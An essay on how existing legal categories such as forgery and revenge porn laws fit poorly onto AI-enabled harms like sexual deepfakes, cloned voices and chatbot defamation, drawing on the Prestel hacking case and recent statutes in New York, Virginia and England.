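# How borrowed legal categories distort responses to new AI-enabled harms

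## What it means to borrow a legal category

Since about 2017, software has let people with little technical skill create deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated or AI-altered images, videos or recordings in which a person appears to do or say something they did not. People have used the technique to make nude pictures of classmates and celebrities and to imitate relatives on the telephone. Chatbots have also generated false accusations against real people, with no human author. Few countries had laws written for any of this, so legislators, police and courts relied on existing ones. They have treated fabricated nudes as revenge porn (the popular name for sharing real intimate images without consent) or, where the picture shows a minor, as child pornography. They have treated cloned voices as impersonation or fraud, chatbots' false accusations as defamation, and a person's face and voice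 as a kind of property.

Each of these is a borrowed category, an existing legal or moral class of wrong that people apply to conduct its makers did not have in mind. Borrowing is common and often works. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, observe that most existing law fits most new technologies most of the time. For example, someone who invents a new device still may not hit anyone with it. But a category comes with assumptions about who the offender is, who the victim is and what the injury is. When those assumptions are wrong for the new case, they can affect how much blame falls on a victim, whether the police act and how the next statute is worded.

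### The parts of a category

Lawyers define a crime by its elements, the facts a prosecutor must prove before a court may convict. *Chapter 2 Key facts checklist*, an Oxford University Press revision aid for law students, divides the outward elements into conduct, circumstances and results. The defendant's state of mind can also be an element. *Mens rea and actus reus*, a glossary entry from ICLR, England's law-reporting council, describes it as anything from conscious planning down to recklessness or negligence. Some offences require no guilty state of mind. *Elements of Crimes*, an open textbook from Achieving the Dream, explains that a prosecution fails if any element goes unproved and that a single element may separate two crimes, as malice aforethought separated murder from manslaughter at common law. Civil wrongs such as defamation also have elements, but the injured person must prove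 them.

Besides the elements of a wrong, a legal category includes a protected interest, a remedy and an enforcer, which statutes set out less neatly. In England, a person commits forgery by making a false "instrument", intending that someone will use it to get another person to accept it as genuine and so act to their own or someone else's loss. The offence protects people's trust in documents. Its remedy is punishment, which does little for a bank that has paid out on a false cheque. The police and public prosecutors enforce it, whereas in defamation the injured person has to find both the money to sue and somebody to sue.

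A legal category also implies a story. In forgery, a forger writes a false cheque, a clerk believes it, and the bank pays. The elements of the offence more or less generalize that story. Someone must make something intended to deceive someone else, and the loss must follow from that person's belief in it. People who borrow the category for new conduct must find something in the new facts to match each element.

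### Forgery without a forged document

Between October 1984 and January 1985, two British computer enthusiasts, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen, used home computers to get into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. Subscribers logged on with a ten-digit customer number and a password, and the two men typed in other people's. The House of Lords' *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), the judgment of what was then the country's highest court, records that they obtained information they had no right to, altered stored data and caused charges to other people's accounts. They did it more to show off their skill than to make money. No offence in England covered breaking into a computer, so prosecutors charged them with forgery.

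The choice had some basis in the law. When Parliament rewrote the law of forgery in 1981, it tried to account for machines. It defined an instrument to include any disc, tape, sound track "or other device" that held recorded or stored information, and a separate clause allowed a machine to stand in for the person deceived. The old category of forgery still failed, despite this recent update.

The indictment repeated the statutory phrase about a device without saying which device, and nobody asked before the trial. The judge seems to have been the first to raise the matter, when he asked counsel at the close of the prosecution's case, "what is the instrument?" He then left the jury to decide, as a question of fact, whether electronic impulses held for a moment could be an instrument. The jury convicted both men on every count in April 1986, and they received fines of £750 and £600.

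In the House of Lords, the Crown argued that the man who typed a false customer number into the Prestel computer had made a device on which information was recorded or stored. When a subscriber typed a number, the computer held it in a small area of memory, part of what the engineers called the user segment, while comparing it with the list of subscribers, and then wiped the area clean. That memory was made of chips or magnetic cores, which are physical devices. The Crown said the memory was therefore a device of this kind while it held the false number.

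The Court of Appeal had already quashed the convictions in July 1987, for several reasons. When the Law Commission proposed the new law, it took the view that a forged document carries two messages: one about itself (this is a cheque) and one for the reader to act on (pay so much). The digits in the user segment did not carry both. The words "recorded or stored" also suggest that something lasts, and here nothing did. The oddest problem was that, on the prosecution's theory, the user segment was both the forgery and the thing the forgery deceived. The clause about deceiving machines makes sense for a counterfeit card in a cash dispenser, because the card and the dispenser are separate objects, but Gold and Schifreen's case involved only one machine, which could not sensibly be both.

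On 21 April 1988 the House of Lords dismissed the prosecution's appeal solely on the meaning of the words "recorded or stored". Lord Brandon held that both words mean keeping something for an appreciable time so that somebody can retrieve it later. There was therefore no instrument and no forgery, and he left the other questions unanswered, including whether a forger must be aware of the facts that make the thing a false instrument. That question mattered because it had never occurred to either man that he might be breaking the forgery Act. Lord Brandon also agreed with the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Lane, who had called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act not designed for them. The phrase refers to Procrustes, who in Greek legend stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed.

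Two men went free because ten digits had not stayed in a chip long enough. How long the digits stayed there made no difference to the people whose accounts the men had used or to anyone at British Telecom.

### Writing a new category

Parliament could have stretched forgery a little further to cover hacking. In November 1987, the MP Alex Carlile asked the Home Office whether it would do so by amending the definition of an instrument (Hansard, 1987). Two years later, Lord Lloyd of Kilgerran asked what the government would do to make "deception" in the Theft Acts include the deception of a machine (Hansard, 1989). Both proposals would have kept existing offences and extended them to computers.

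The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, preferred new law to stretching the old. Michael Colvin, the MP who carried its recommendations into a bill, explained the reasoning to the Commons in February 1990 (Hansard, 1990). He said that stretching or patching the existing criminal law would not deter anyone, and that computers needed special laws just as the first motor cars had, even though Britain already had plenty of law on horse-drawn carriages. The bill protected the trustworthiness of computers, not the information inside them. Colvin declined to create a property right in information, which would have raised questions about privacy and freedom of information that might take ten years to settle. In his example, a hacker who gets into a hospital's computer and changes nothing has still done damage, because a manager who discovers the intrusion may have to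 check every record.

Colvin's statistics are weaker evidence than his example. Of 270 cases of computer misuse that the Department of Trade and Industry had verified over five years, six reached court and three ended in successful prosecutions for fraud. He took this as proof that the law was inadequate. But he had just told the House that organisations were embarrassed to admit to break-ins, which would produce the same figures even under a perfect statute. Not every borrowed law had failed, either. A speaker in the May debate, also recorded in Hansard (1990), mentioned some success with the criminal damage legislation of 1971, but considered the forgery Act's uselessness to the police a good reason for the bill.

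Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has almost nothing in common with forgery, as a comparison of the two shows.

| Part | Forgery (1981) | Unauthorised access (1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making a false instrument | Causing a computer to perform any function |
| State of mind | Intending that somebody, or a machine, will accept the instrument as genuine and that loss will follow | Intending to get access to a program or data, and knowing that the access is unauthorised |
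| Dupe | A person or a machine | None |
| Protected interest | Trust in documents | Trustworthiness of computers |
| Implied story | A crook passes a false paper to a clerk | An intruder tries a door he has no right to open |

The new offence also rests on a borrowed comparison. Colvin compared computer security to locking one's house against burglars, and the thesis *Computer misuse and the law* describes the justification for section 1 as a response to digital trespass. The drafters kept the idea of entry without permission but did not require a building. They drew the offence so broadly that a person commits it by making a computer do anything with the necessary intent and knowledge, whether or not he gains access. Security professionals have since complained that it catches legitimate research, so a purpose-built category can fit badly too. The Scottish Law Commission, looking at the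 same problem, reported one school of thought that saw no case for special computer crimes when the underlying difficulties arose in many other activities.

### Ways in which old rules fail

Railways, radio and frozen embryos all raised legal problems when they were new, as hacking did. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) sorts such problems into four kinds. One is that a technology may need laws of its own, as motor traffic needed rules of the road. Another is uncertainty about which existing rule applies. When the Davises, a Tennessee couple, divorced and fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court ordered joint control. The state's Supreme Court then decided that the embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the couple's interests directly.

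A rule may also clearly apply but serve its purpose badly. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it catches conduct that its purpose does not cover, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct that its purpose does cover. Bennett Moses illustrates both with a ban on vehicles in a park, which would keep out a silent car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit and might let in a noisy one that flew overhead. Her real example is American disability law, which, as the Supreme Court had read it, protected people against discrimination for an existing impairment but probably did not protect a healthy worker whose genes predicted an illness. The last kind of problem is obsolescence. A California rule of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. The rule made sense when there were few other ways to establish paternity, but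 much less sense once blood tests were available, and the state changed it in 1980.

Gold and Schifreen's case passed through three of these conditions in four years. At the trial, the law was so uncertain that the judge left the question to the jury. The Lords' ruling made it certain but under-inclusive. Parliament then decided that the subject needed its own law.

Another of Bennett Moses's examples is closely relevant to deepfakes. Until in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule about "the mother" needed no explanation. Afterwards the word could mean either of two women. The phrase "a picture of her" has changed in a similar way. It used to imply that she had stood in front of a camera, but now the picture may show her face on a body that belongs to no one. A drafter can decide in advance whether roller skates count as vehicles,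 but cannot easily provide for a concept splitting in two when it has always been single. This is partly why Bennett Moses doubts that technology-neutral wording is enough on its own.

Crootof and Ard distinguish three kinds of legal uncertainty about new technology. Application uncertainty concerns whether and how existing law covers the technology, such as whether a speed limit written for human drivers binds a self-driving car. Normative uncertainty concerns whether the rule, so applied, still serves its purpose. If speed limits exist because people react slowly, perhaps a car that reacts faster should be exempt, but that reasoning fails if the limits exist to cut pollution. Institutional uncertainty concerns who should decide. A court can extend the speed limit to the new car but has no general power to make law, a legislature lacks the specialists, and a road safety agency may know little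 about robots. The US Congress faced similar doubt over railway rates in 1887 and created a new commission because it did not trust ordinary courts to act quickly or expertly enough.

These questions are easy to confuse, and a neat answer to one may be a poor answer to the next. Crootof and Ard describe a group of experts who had to decide whether the laws of war protect civilian data as they protect civilian objects. The experts reasoned that an object is visible and tangible, so an army may not destroy a local bank branch, but the customers' account records get no protection as objects. This is a defensible reading of the word "object", but it is of little use in protecting civilians. The forgery example has much the same problem, because it produced a careful answer about the meaning of "stored" but left no room to ask why that meaning should matter.

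The comparison chosen early on can also determine much of the later response. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review of metaphors in technology policy for the Institute for Law & AI, traces their influence on invention, political agendas and court cases. For instance, American military planners described "cyberspace" as another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, which helped lead to a separate Cyber Command. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups chose policing. Metaphors therefore seem to shift opinion only slightly, though the shift matters more when it ends up in a statute.

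### What counts as distortion

A response to an AI-enabled harm is distorted when it follows an assumption of the borrowed legal category that does not fit the harm. The response may be a criminal charge, a verdict, the wording of a statute or an onlooker's opinion of the victim. The definition is narrow so that evidence can count against a claim of distortion, and a disappointing response to a deepfake does not qualify on its own. Testing the claim requires describing the harm without the category's vocabulary, identifying the assumption that does not fit, and checking whether the response followed that assumption or the harm as described.

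Distortion is close to what the Institute for Law & AI review calls governance misspecification, in which a legal term that was once a good enough proxy for a goal stops being one. Distortion is broader because it also covers people who apply no legal term and just picture the offence in the usual way.

Several kinds of failure fall outside the definition because no category has misled anyone. Police may lack staff or be unable to reach an offender abroad, and a legislature may leave some harmful speech alone on purpose to protect free expression. Self-interest can also explain why lawmakers respond to some harms and neglect others. Crootof and Ard note that roughly a year after deepfakes entered public consciousness, the US Congress required its intelligence chief to report foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections. They attribute this speed to power, since the expected victims were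 politicians. Anyone who thinks that borrowed categories explain the neglect of other victims has to show that this simpler explanation is not enough.

In the Prestel case, the borrowed category distorted the prosecution but not the acquittal. The prosecution spent a trial and two appeals on the properties of an "instrument" when the injury was an intrusion. The judges refused to stretch the words of the statute, and Lord Lane thought that making new crimes was Parliament's job. British Telecom went without a remedy because no law prohibited what the two men did. That is a gap in the law rather than a distortion, although the two can look identical to the victim.

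The test has a lasting weakness because people disagree about what the harm is. Crootof and Ard similarly say of legal purposes generally that the verdict on a rule depends on who is assessing it. Colvin located the harm of hacking in lost trust, while others wanted to place it in the information. For fabricated nudes, the candidates include humiliation, loss of privacy, false belief and loss of control over one's own body. The test works best where the category's assumption is wrong on every plausible account of the harm.

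### Three invented cases

Three examples, invented so that the facts stay fixed while the category changes, put these ideas to work.

In example A, a stranger copies a holiday photograph that a woman has posted publicly. He runs it through a nudification tool, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or near-nude one, and posts the realistic result with a label saying it is fake. He has made a synthetic intimate image, meaning a fabricated sexual or nude picture of a real, identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. He has not broken a confidence, since she never gave him a private picture, and because of the label he has arguably not lied. She may still have to face colleagues who have seen the image. The example is therefore hard to fit into any legal category that treats the wrong as betrayal or deceit.

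In example B, a caller uses a cloned voice. In one version, he imitates a woman's son and persuades her to send money. In another, he imitates a public official and gives thousands of households false instructions without asking for money. In both versions, the listeners have a grievance, and so does the person whose voice he cloned, who may be the last to find out. The legal response depends largely on which of them the borrowed category treats as the victim and whether it requires a financial loss.

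In example C, somebody asks a chatbot about a real man, and it produces a fluent but false account of him embezzling money. An employer who reads it may believe it as readily as a newspaper report. But nobody decided to accuse him. The user only asked a question, and the company that runs the chatbot had probably never heard of him. If he has to prove what the speaker knew or intended, he must first establish who the speaker was.

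## Revenge porn laws applied to fabricated images

US state legislatures wrote most of their revenge porn laws in the 2010s, with a particular kind of case in mind. *How Iowa's "Revenge Porn" and AI-Generated Porn Laws Disproportionately Harm Women* (Arkfeld, 2026) retells a well-known example, in which a woman called Jane let her boyfriend photograph her naked, and after they broke up he posted the pictures on a pornographic website with her contact information.

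In the story, the picture is real, Jane allowed it in confidence, the man was her partner, and he published it to hurt her. Drafters turned most of this into elements: an authentic image of the person, her reasonable expectation that it would stay private, distribution without her consent, and an intent to harass or harm her. Arkfeld mentions states that kept even more of the story, requiring that the two people had been intimate partners, that identifying information appeared alongside the picture, or that the victim had not photographed herself.

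### The holiday photograph

In example A, the stranger who turned a woman's holiday photograph into a labelled fake nude distributed an image, so the distribution element is satisfied. The other three elements are harder to satisfy.

Arizona's statute, for example, prohibits disclosing "an image of another" person in a state of nudity. The woman in example A was dressed. The software kept her face and invented a body, so a court would first have to decide whether the result is an image of her. *Pornographic Deepfakes* (Delfino, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which this doubt alone is enough to defeat the victim's complaint. Othello believes that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and after they break up, he pastes her face from his own photographs onto a pornographic video and uploads it with her contact details. He is the typical vengeful ex-partner, yet the police tell her that he has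 broken no law. They even doubt that she is a victim, since she did not own the photographs and he used only her face.

The woman in example A cannot claim an expectation of privacy in either image. She published the holiday photograph, and the nude was never a real photograph that she could have expected to keep private.

The stranger may have wanted to humiliate the woman depicted, but he may equally have wanted to try out the software, amuse his friends or attract followers. The label "revenge porn" makes it easier for him to claim one of these other motives.

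### Intent to harm

Foley (2021), in *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You*, counted 50 revenge porn statutes as of 2020, covering 48 states, Washington, D.C. and Guam. Of these, 36 required some form of intent to harm the victim. Florida required intent to cause substantial emotional harm, while Pennsylvania required only intent to annoy.

In a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group, nearly 80% of those who admitted sharing somebody's sexual image without consent said they had not meant to hurt the person. The figure has become a standard argument for reform, and Foley and Arkfeld both rely on it, so it has less independent support than its frequent repetition suggests. The respondents also had reason to deny malice, and they were describing real images, not fabricated ones. But even if the figure is wrong by a wide margin, requiring proof of intent to harm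 would still let many offenders go.

Foley illustrates this with the case of a man who sent naked photographs of his girlfriend to his father to brag about her. Another example is Marines United, a Facebook group with about 30,000 members, which hosted thousands of explicit photographs of servicewomen under a code of conduct that prohibited threats, harm and harassment.

The mismatch is probably worse for fabricated images, since a stranger with an app, unlike an ex-partner, may have no history with the victim. *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn and Toparlak, 2024), a legal opinion arguing for wider criminal laws, points out that the nudification app Clothoff advertises itself as a source of humour, which gives its users a ready defence.

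The intent requirement may also reflect concern about the First Amendment, not just the revenge story. Foley divides the statutes into those based on harassment, which require intent, and those based on privacy, which do not. The privacy-based statutes are more exposed to First Amendment challenges, but Foley thinks they should survive because they restrict speech regardless of its message and so face a less demanding test in court. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld such a law in 2019. But a cautious legislator drafting in 2015 could reasonably have added an intent requirement to reduce the risk of the law being struck down, and that would be a trade-off rather than a distortion.

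The 2020 count is old, and a reliable replacement is hard to find. Even the number of states with any revenge porn law is uncertain in the recent literature. Arkfeld gives 48 on one page and 35 on the next, and the lower figure comes from a 2017 newspaper article. Some states with the requirement have kept it while amending their laws to cover deepfakes.

### Repairs in Virginia and New York

Delfino wrote in 2019 that no state made it a crime to create or distribute pornographic deepfakes. Virginia amended its revenge porn statute that year. The statute covers a nude image created "by any means whatsoever", and under the amendment the person depicted can be anyone whose picture the maker used and who is recognisable by her face, likeness or another feature.

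This settles the doubt about authenticity. It also settles who the victim is, since a face-swapped video shows two people and Virginia protects whichever of them viewers can recognise, normally the one whose face appears. Allen (2022), in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission’s final report on intimate image abuse*, argues that the video also violates the adult actress whose face the maker erases, but a recognisability test will seldom help her.

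Virginia law doesn't separately require that the victim expected privacy. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that he had no authority to share the image, and he must have acted maliciously and with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. The stranger in example A could no longer successfully argue that the law doesn't cover the picture, but he could still show that he lacked the required malice or intent.

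New York went through the same process in 2023, and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1042A* (2023) shows the changes by printing the deleted words beside the new ones. The state's 2019 offence applied to an image taken when the person depicted reasonably expected it to remain private. The amended offence includes an image "created or altered by digitization", and the prosecution must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person depicted did not consent to its publication. The expectation of privacy is now only one example of how consent may be missing.

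The senators left the motive requirement unchanged, so New York State Senate's *Unlawful dissemination or publication of an intimate image* still requires the defendant to intend harm to somebody's "emotional, financial or physical welfare". The offence also keeps an exception for images involving "voluntary exposure in a public or commercial setting", which is sensible for real pornography. A person who sells face-swapped videos could try to use this exception, since the performer's body did come from a commercial film. The argument is poor, because the person depicted is the one whose face appears, but somebody drafting with fakes in mind would probably have ruled it out.

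The civil law has a worse problem. According to Counsel Stack's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication*, a database copy of the provision that lets victims sue, the provision also covers images created or altered by digitization. But it also requires that the image "was taken" when the person reasonably expected it to remain private. Legislators therefore added fabricated images but kept a condition that a fake made from a public photograph cannot meet. This is distortion on any account of the harm, because the injury does not depend on whether the original photograph was private.

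LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07202* (2025) reproduces a bill that two senators introduced in April 2025 to repeal and replace New York's criminal section. The old wording, including the requirement of intent to harm, was still in place that September, according to WomensLaw's *Unlawful dissemination or publication of an intimate image*.

### England's sharing offence

A 2015 offence in England and Wales punished anyone who shared a private sexual image without consent, intending to distress the person shown. It excluded images that someone had altered to make them private and sexual, so a man who shared a sexual deepfake of a colleague did not commit this offence even if he meant to upset her.

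The Law Commission's review, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), describes the offences around this law as a patchwork. Each offence fitted the scenario that had prompted it. The voyeurism offence required the victim to be doing something private in a place that offered privacy, so it did not cover men who photographed up women's skirts in public. Parliament wrote another offence for them, which left out photographs down women's blouses. In 2022 Parliament added an offence of filming women who were breastfeeding.

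The Commission recommended making it an offence to take or share an intimate image without the person's consent, whatever the defendant's motive, unless he reasonably believed that she consented. It found that people share such images as a joke, for money, for status or in exchange for other images, and under the existing law a prosecution could fail even against a man who admitted everything except the motive. Over 300 of the consultation's 354 written responses supported the change. Sharing for sexual gratification, or to humiliate, alarm or distress, would be a separate offence with a higher maximum sentence.

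The sharing offences in the Online Safety Act 2023 have been in force since January 2024 and apply to a photograph or film that shows, "or appears to show", another person in an intimate state. In example A, the stranger commits the basic offence when he posts the picture. The label should not help him, because the offence depends on what the picture appears to show, not on whether anyone believes it is real.

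### Whether to punish the maker

If the stranger keeps the picture on his own computer, the distribution element is not met either. The Law Commission recommended against making it an offence to create an intimate image, and Parliament at first followed that advice.

The Commission accepted that making such images could cause harm, but concluded from its evidence that most of the harm came from sharing the image or threatening to share it. Allen draws further reasons from the full report. A woman who does not know the image exists suffers little or no harm, whereas a secret photograph of her real body violates her privacy more tangibly, whether or not she finds out. Punishing a person for what he makes in private would also interfere too much with his freedom of expression.

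Allen replies that the Commission contradicts itself by also recommending that prosecutors should not have to prove harm. Allen takes this to mean that the wrong lies in the act, in which case the victim's ignorance does not excuse the maker. The objection is weaker than it looks, because legislators can prohibit conduct that is usually harmful without making prosecutors prove harm each time, as they do with speeding. The Commission was asking a separate question, whether making images was harmful enough to prohibit at all.

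Voyeurism is a more difficult comparison for the Commission. Secretly filming a woman in the shower is a crime even if she never learns of it and so never feels any harm. McGlynn and Toparlak call sexually explicit deepfakes "the new voyeurism" and want the law to treat them the same way. The Commission's answer depends on voyeurism involving a real body in front of a camera. That distinction works if the harm lies in exposing something private, because a nudified picture reveals nothing true about anyone, but not if the harm lies in losing control over one's own sexual image, which can happen without a camera.

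The line between taking and making is also awkward in practice. The Commission would have counted an intimate image as taken if software modified it instantly, as a filter does. Using an app that digitally undressed people live through a phone's camera would apparently have led to a conviction, while using the same software on a saved holiday photograph would have been legal.

Many people's first objection to a creation offence is that nobody should go to prison for a fantasy. McGlynn and Toparlak answer that a fantasy stays in the head, whereas a deepfake is a file that its maker can send, lose or have stolen, and they describe women who experience the image itself as a threat. This is their most persuasive practical point, but it would equally justify punishing a former partner who still has real nude photographs, since that creates the same risk of a leak. The Commission also declined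 to make possession an offence, partly because people forget what their devices contain. Dutch law is more consistent, since it punishes both making a sexual image unlawfully and having one. In November 2023 a Dutch court applied it to a deepfake for the first time and sentenced the man, who had also distributed the video, to 180 hours of community service.

The other common objection is that the offence would be hard to enforce, since the police will rarely learn of a picture that its maker never shows to anyone. McGlynn and Toparlak concede this, but expect the offence to work mainly through companies, because British and European platform rules depend on whether content is illegal. After the British government proposed a creation offence in 2024, the largest deepfake pornography site and a leading nudification app blocked visitors from the UK. That is good evidence that operators pay attention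 to criminal law, though it does not show how many users gave up. McGlynn and Toparlak also cite the 2017 survey, in which most of the people who admitted image-based abuse named criminal penalties as the best deterrent, though it is easy for people to say afterwards that a law would have stopped them.

Even supporters of the offence worry about its use against schoolchildren, who often use these apps on classmates. McGlynn and Toparlak rely on the guidance that most countries give prosecutors to keep young people out of court, and they recommend education, warnings and community work.

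### The creation offences now in force

The 2024 proposal brought motive back by covering only makers who intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or who acted for sexual gratification. McGlynn and Toparlak objected that this left room for defences of art and humour. Ward (2025), in *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, likewise argued for an offence based on the absence of consent.

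Parliament eventually adopted that view in section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Such an image looks like a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state but is wholly or partly fabricated. Someone who edits a genuine nude photograph without making it show anything more does not commit this offence. The maximum penalty is currently six months in prison.

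Requesting such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it and wherever the person receiving the request is. Prosecutors normally have six months from a minor offence to bring a case. To allow for late discovery, Parliament gave them six months here from when they have enough evidence, up to three years after the offence.

The act addresses the free speech concern by letting a defendant avoid conviction if he proves he had a reasonable excuse, a term it does not define. Within two years, the government must publish a review of how the defence is working. The offences came into force on 6 February 2026. Three weeks earlier, in the letter *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, Davies-Jones (2026) told the chair of the Commons Justice Committee that she had signed the necessary regulations and mentioned the intense public reaction to such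 images.

Other places did this before England. In 2022 the Australian state of Victoria made it an offence to produce an intimate image without consent, and the statute gives the example of pasting someone's face onto a naked body from an online magazine. Texas followed in 2023 with a law on deepfake videos that required an intent to deceive. As passed, that law would not have covered example A, both because the picture was a still and because the stranger labelled it.

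The table compares the laws on one version of example A, in which the stranger acted for his own amusement and the prosecution cannot show otherwise.

| Law | Covers fabricated images | Motive required | Sharing required | Is the stranger guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2015 offence | No | Intent to distress | Yes | No |
| Virginia, since 2019 | Yes | Intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Yes | Probably not |
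| New York, since 2023 | Yes | Intent to harm | Yes | Probably not |
| England, sharing offence in force since 2024 | Yes | None for the basic offence | Yes | Yes |
| England, creation offence in force since 2026 | Yes | None | No | Yes, even if he never posts it |

### Twelve websites in New York

On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized the domain names of 12 websites selling sexual deepfakes, mainly of celebrities. According to the office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the people under investigation had used AI tools on existing pictures of about 1,200 people, overwhelmingly women. The office called the seizure the largest known of its kind. The case has little in common with revenge porn, since strangers made the videos of actors, athletes and politicians and sold them to other strangers.

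The legal basis was nevertheless the state's revenge porn offence. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that Bragg pointed to the 2023 legislation when asked which law his office was using. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) adds that the offence is a misdemeanor carrying up to one year in jail, and that prosecutors had charged nobody by the time of the announcement. They did have a court order for the domain names. The office's cybercrime bureau had earlier used the same approach against online shops selling stolen card details.

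Seizing a domain name suits this statute better than a trial would. To convict the sellers, prosecutors would have to prove that they intended to harm somebody's welfare, and the sellers could answer that they intended to make money. Under New York's penal law, intending a result means having it as one's conscious objective, and knowing that it will follow is not enough. A jury might still infer an intent to harm from sites that advertised their videos as deepfakes of named women. But a court can order a seizure without finding anyone guilty, so the question of intent has not yet come up. Federal prosecutors can also use the 2025 Take It Down Act. They seized two similar domains in June 2026, and that September the first man convicted under the act received 15 years, in a case that also involved threats of violence.

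Bragg told reporters that he wanted to pursue "the infrastructure of crime", beginning with the companies that host the material. The 2023 law gives him little help with that because it leaves intact Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Section 230 doesn't protect operators who made the videos themselves, but a site that only let others sell their own videos has a better argument for immunity.

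Some of the remaining difficulties are unrelated to the borrowed category. Seizing a site's address leaves its files in place, so the office has to watch for the same sites under new names. Bragg acknowledged that many more sites were operating. The investigation began with a complaint from one woman who had found images of herself.

The images on those sites were explicit enough to fall within the statute. Cole also describes a newer type, common on X, that alters a real photograph of a well-known woman to give her more revealing clothes or a different body. New York's definition of an intimate part covers only the naked genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, so a picture that swaps a dress for a bikini falls outside it, whatever its maker intended.

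## How the label affects blame for the victim

The name "revenge porn" may also change how people judge the victim. In 2014 the American law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks published *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, an early argument for making the conduct a crime. They preferred the term "nonconsensual pornography" because many offenders are not after revenge and the lack of consent makes the act wrong. They also objected to blaming women who had sent the pictures themselves. A woman who sends her boyfriend a photograph has not agreed to let him publish it, just as a diner who gives a waiter her credit card has not agreed to let him use it for his own purchases.

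Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, legal scholars in Britain, rejected both words in "revenge porn". In their view, "revenge" implies that the victim provoked the offender, and "porn" implies that she was performing for an audience. They proposed "image-based sexual abuse", a wider term for making, taking, sharing or threatening to share sexual images without consent. Legal Cheek (2017), a legal news site, quotes their argument that the criminal law can condemn an activity effectively only if the crime has the right label. Citron and Franks had kept "pornography", so critics of the label agree more about "revenge" than about "porn".

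"Revenge" poorly describes why most people make fabricated images. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, people who admitted making sexual deepfakes in a recent survey most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who shared them usually called it fun or a joke. Only 22% of the makers and 26% of the sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. The label fits the targets better, since they were most often current or former sexual partners.

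### Having the wrong word

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) helps describe how a bad name affects the victim herself. Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where somebody cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because her society has no shared concept for it. The term applies only if the concept is missing because people like her had little say in forming shared concepts. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she had no name for her reason for leaving and called it personal, and her claim failed. The women who organised around her case settled on the phrase "sexual harassment".

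A woman who finds a fabricated nude of herself does have a word for it, but the word came from an offender. "Deepfakes" was the username of a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornographic videos of female celebrities in 2017. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative says in *Guiding the Narrative* that it tries to avoid terms that perpetrators created. McGlynn and Toparlak report that victims struggle to name and understand what happened when the available words, such as "deepfake porn", convey consent and sexual gratification. Fricker's idea explains why this is an injury in its own right. The victim has trouble recognising the wrong, let alone reporting it, while the man who made the image loses nothing by the confusion. It explains less about onlookers, who may understand exactly what happened and blame her anyway.

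The word "fake" causes a separate problem because it suggests that nothing happened. McGlynn and Toparlak object that victims experience the images as real, and describe one who said that her once-treasured original photograph now felt like "the picture of an assault". They prefer "sexual digital forgery". But forgery is also a borrowed category, and it involves deceiving somebody, which the stranger's label in example A prevents.

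Calling the images "fake" does not seem to convince most people that they are harmless. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. They introduced the subject with the phrase "realistic-looking fake porn", which contains both disputed words, "fake" and "porn", and respondents still considered the behaviour harmful. In a 2021 American survey by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, people thought that posting deepfake pornography deserved punishment even when the poster labelled it as fake.

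Offenders are more ready to believe that nothing happened. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed perpetrators and victims for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*. Culture Reframed, an anti-pornography campaign group, quotes their finding that interviewees commonly minimised or denied the harm in their own cases, perpetrators to justify themselves and victims to cope. The group also describes research in which attitudes that excuse or play down sexual assault predicted willingness to make deepfake pornography, while victim-blaming attitudes did not.

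Critics of the label make three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. They argue that the label makes people blame the victim more, that this blame discourages reporting and worsens the police response, and that legal elements such as an expectation of privacy make the victim's own conduct an issue at trial.

### Whether the label raises blame

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the label "revenge porn" changes how much people blame the victim, by describing one case to two groups and using the label for only one of them. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention* (Parton and Rogers, 2026) reviewed 31 studies from five English-speaking countries and left the influence of language to future research. The studies used 16 different terms, most often "revenge porn", so the label may have affected their results. *Passive victim* compared the labels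 "victim" and "survivor", but these are names for a woman after a rape, not for the offence.

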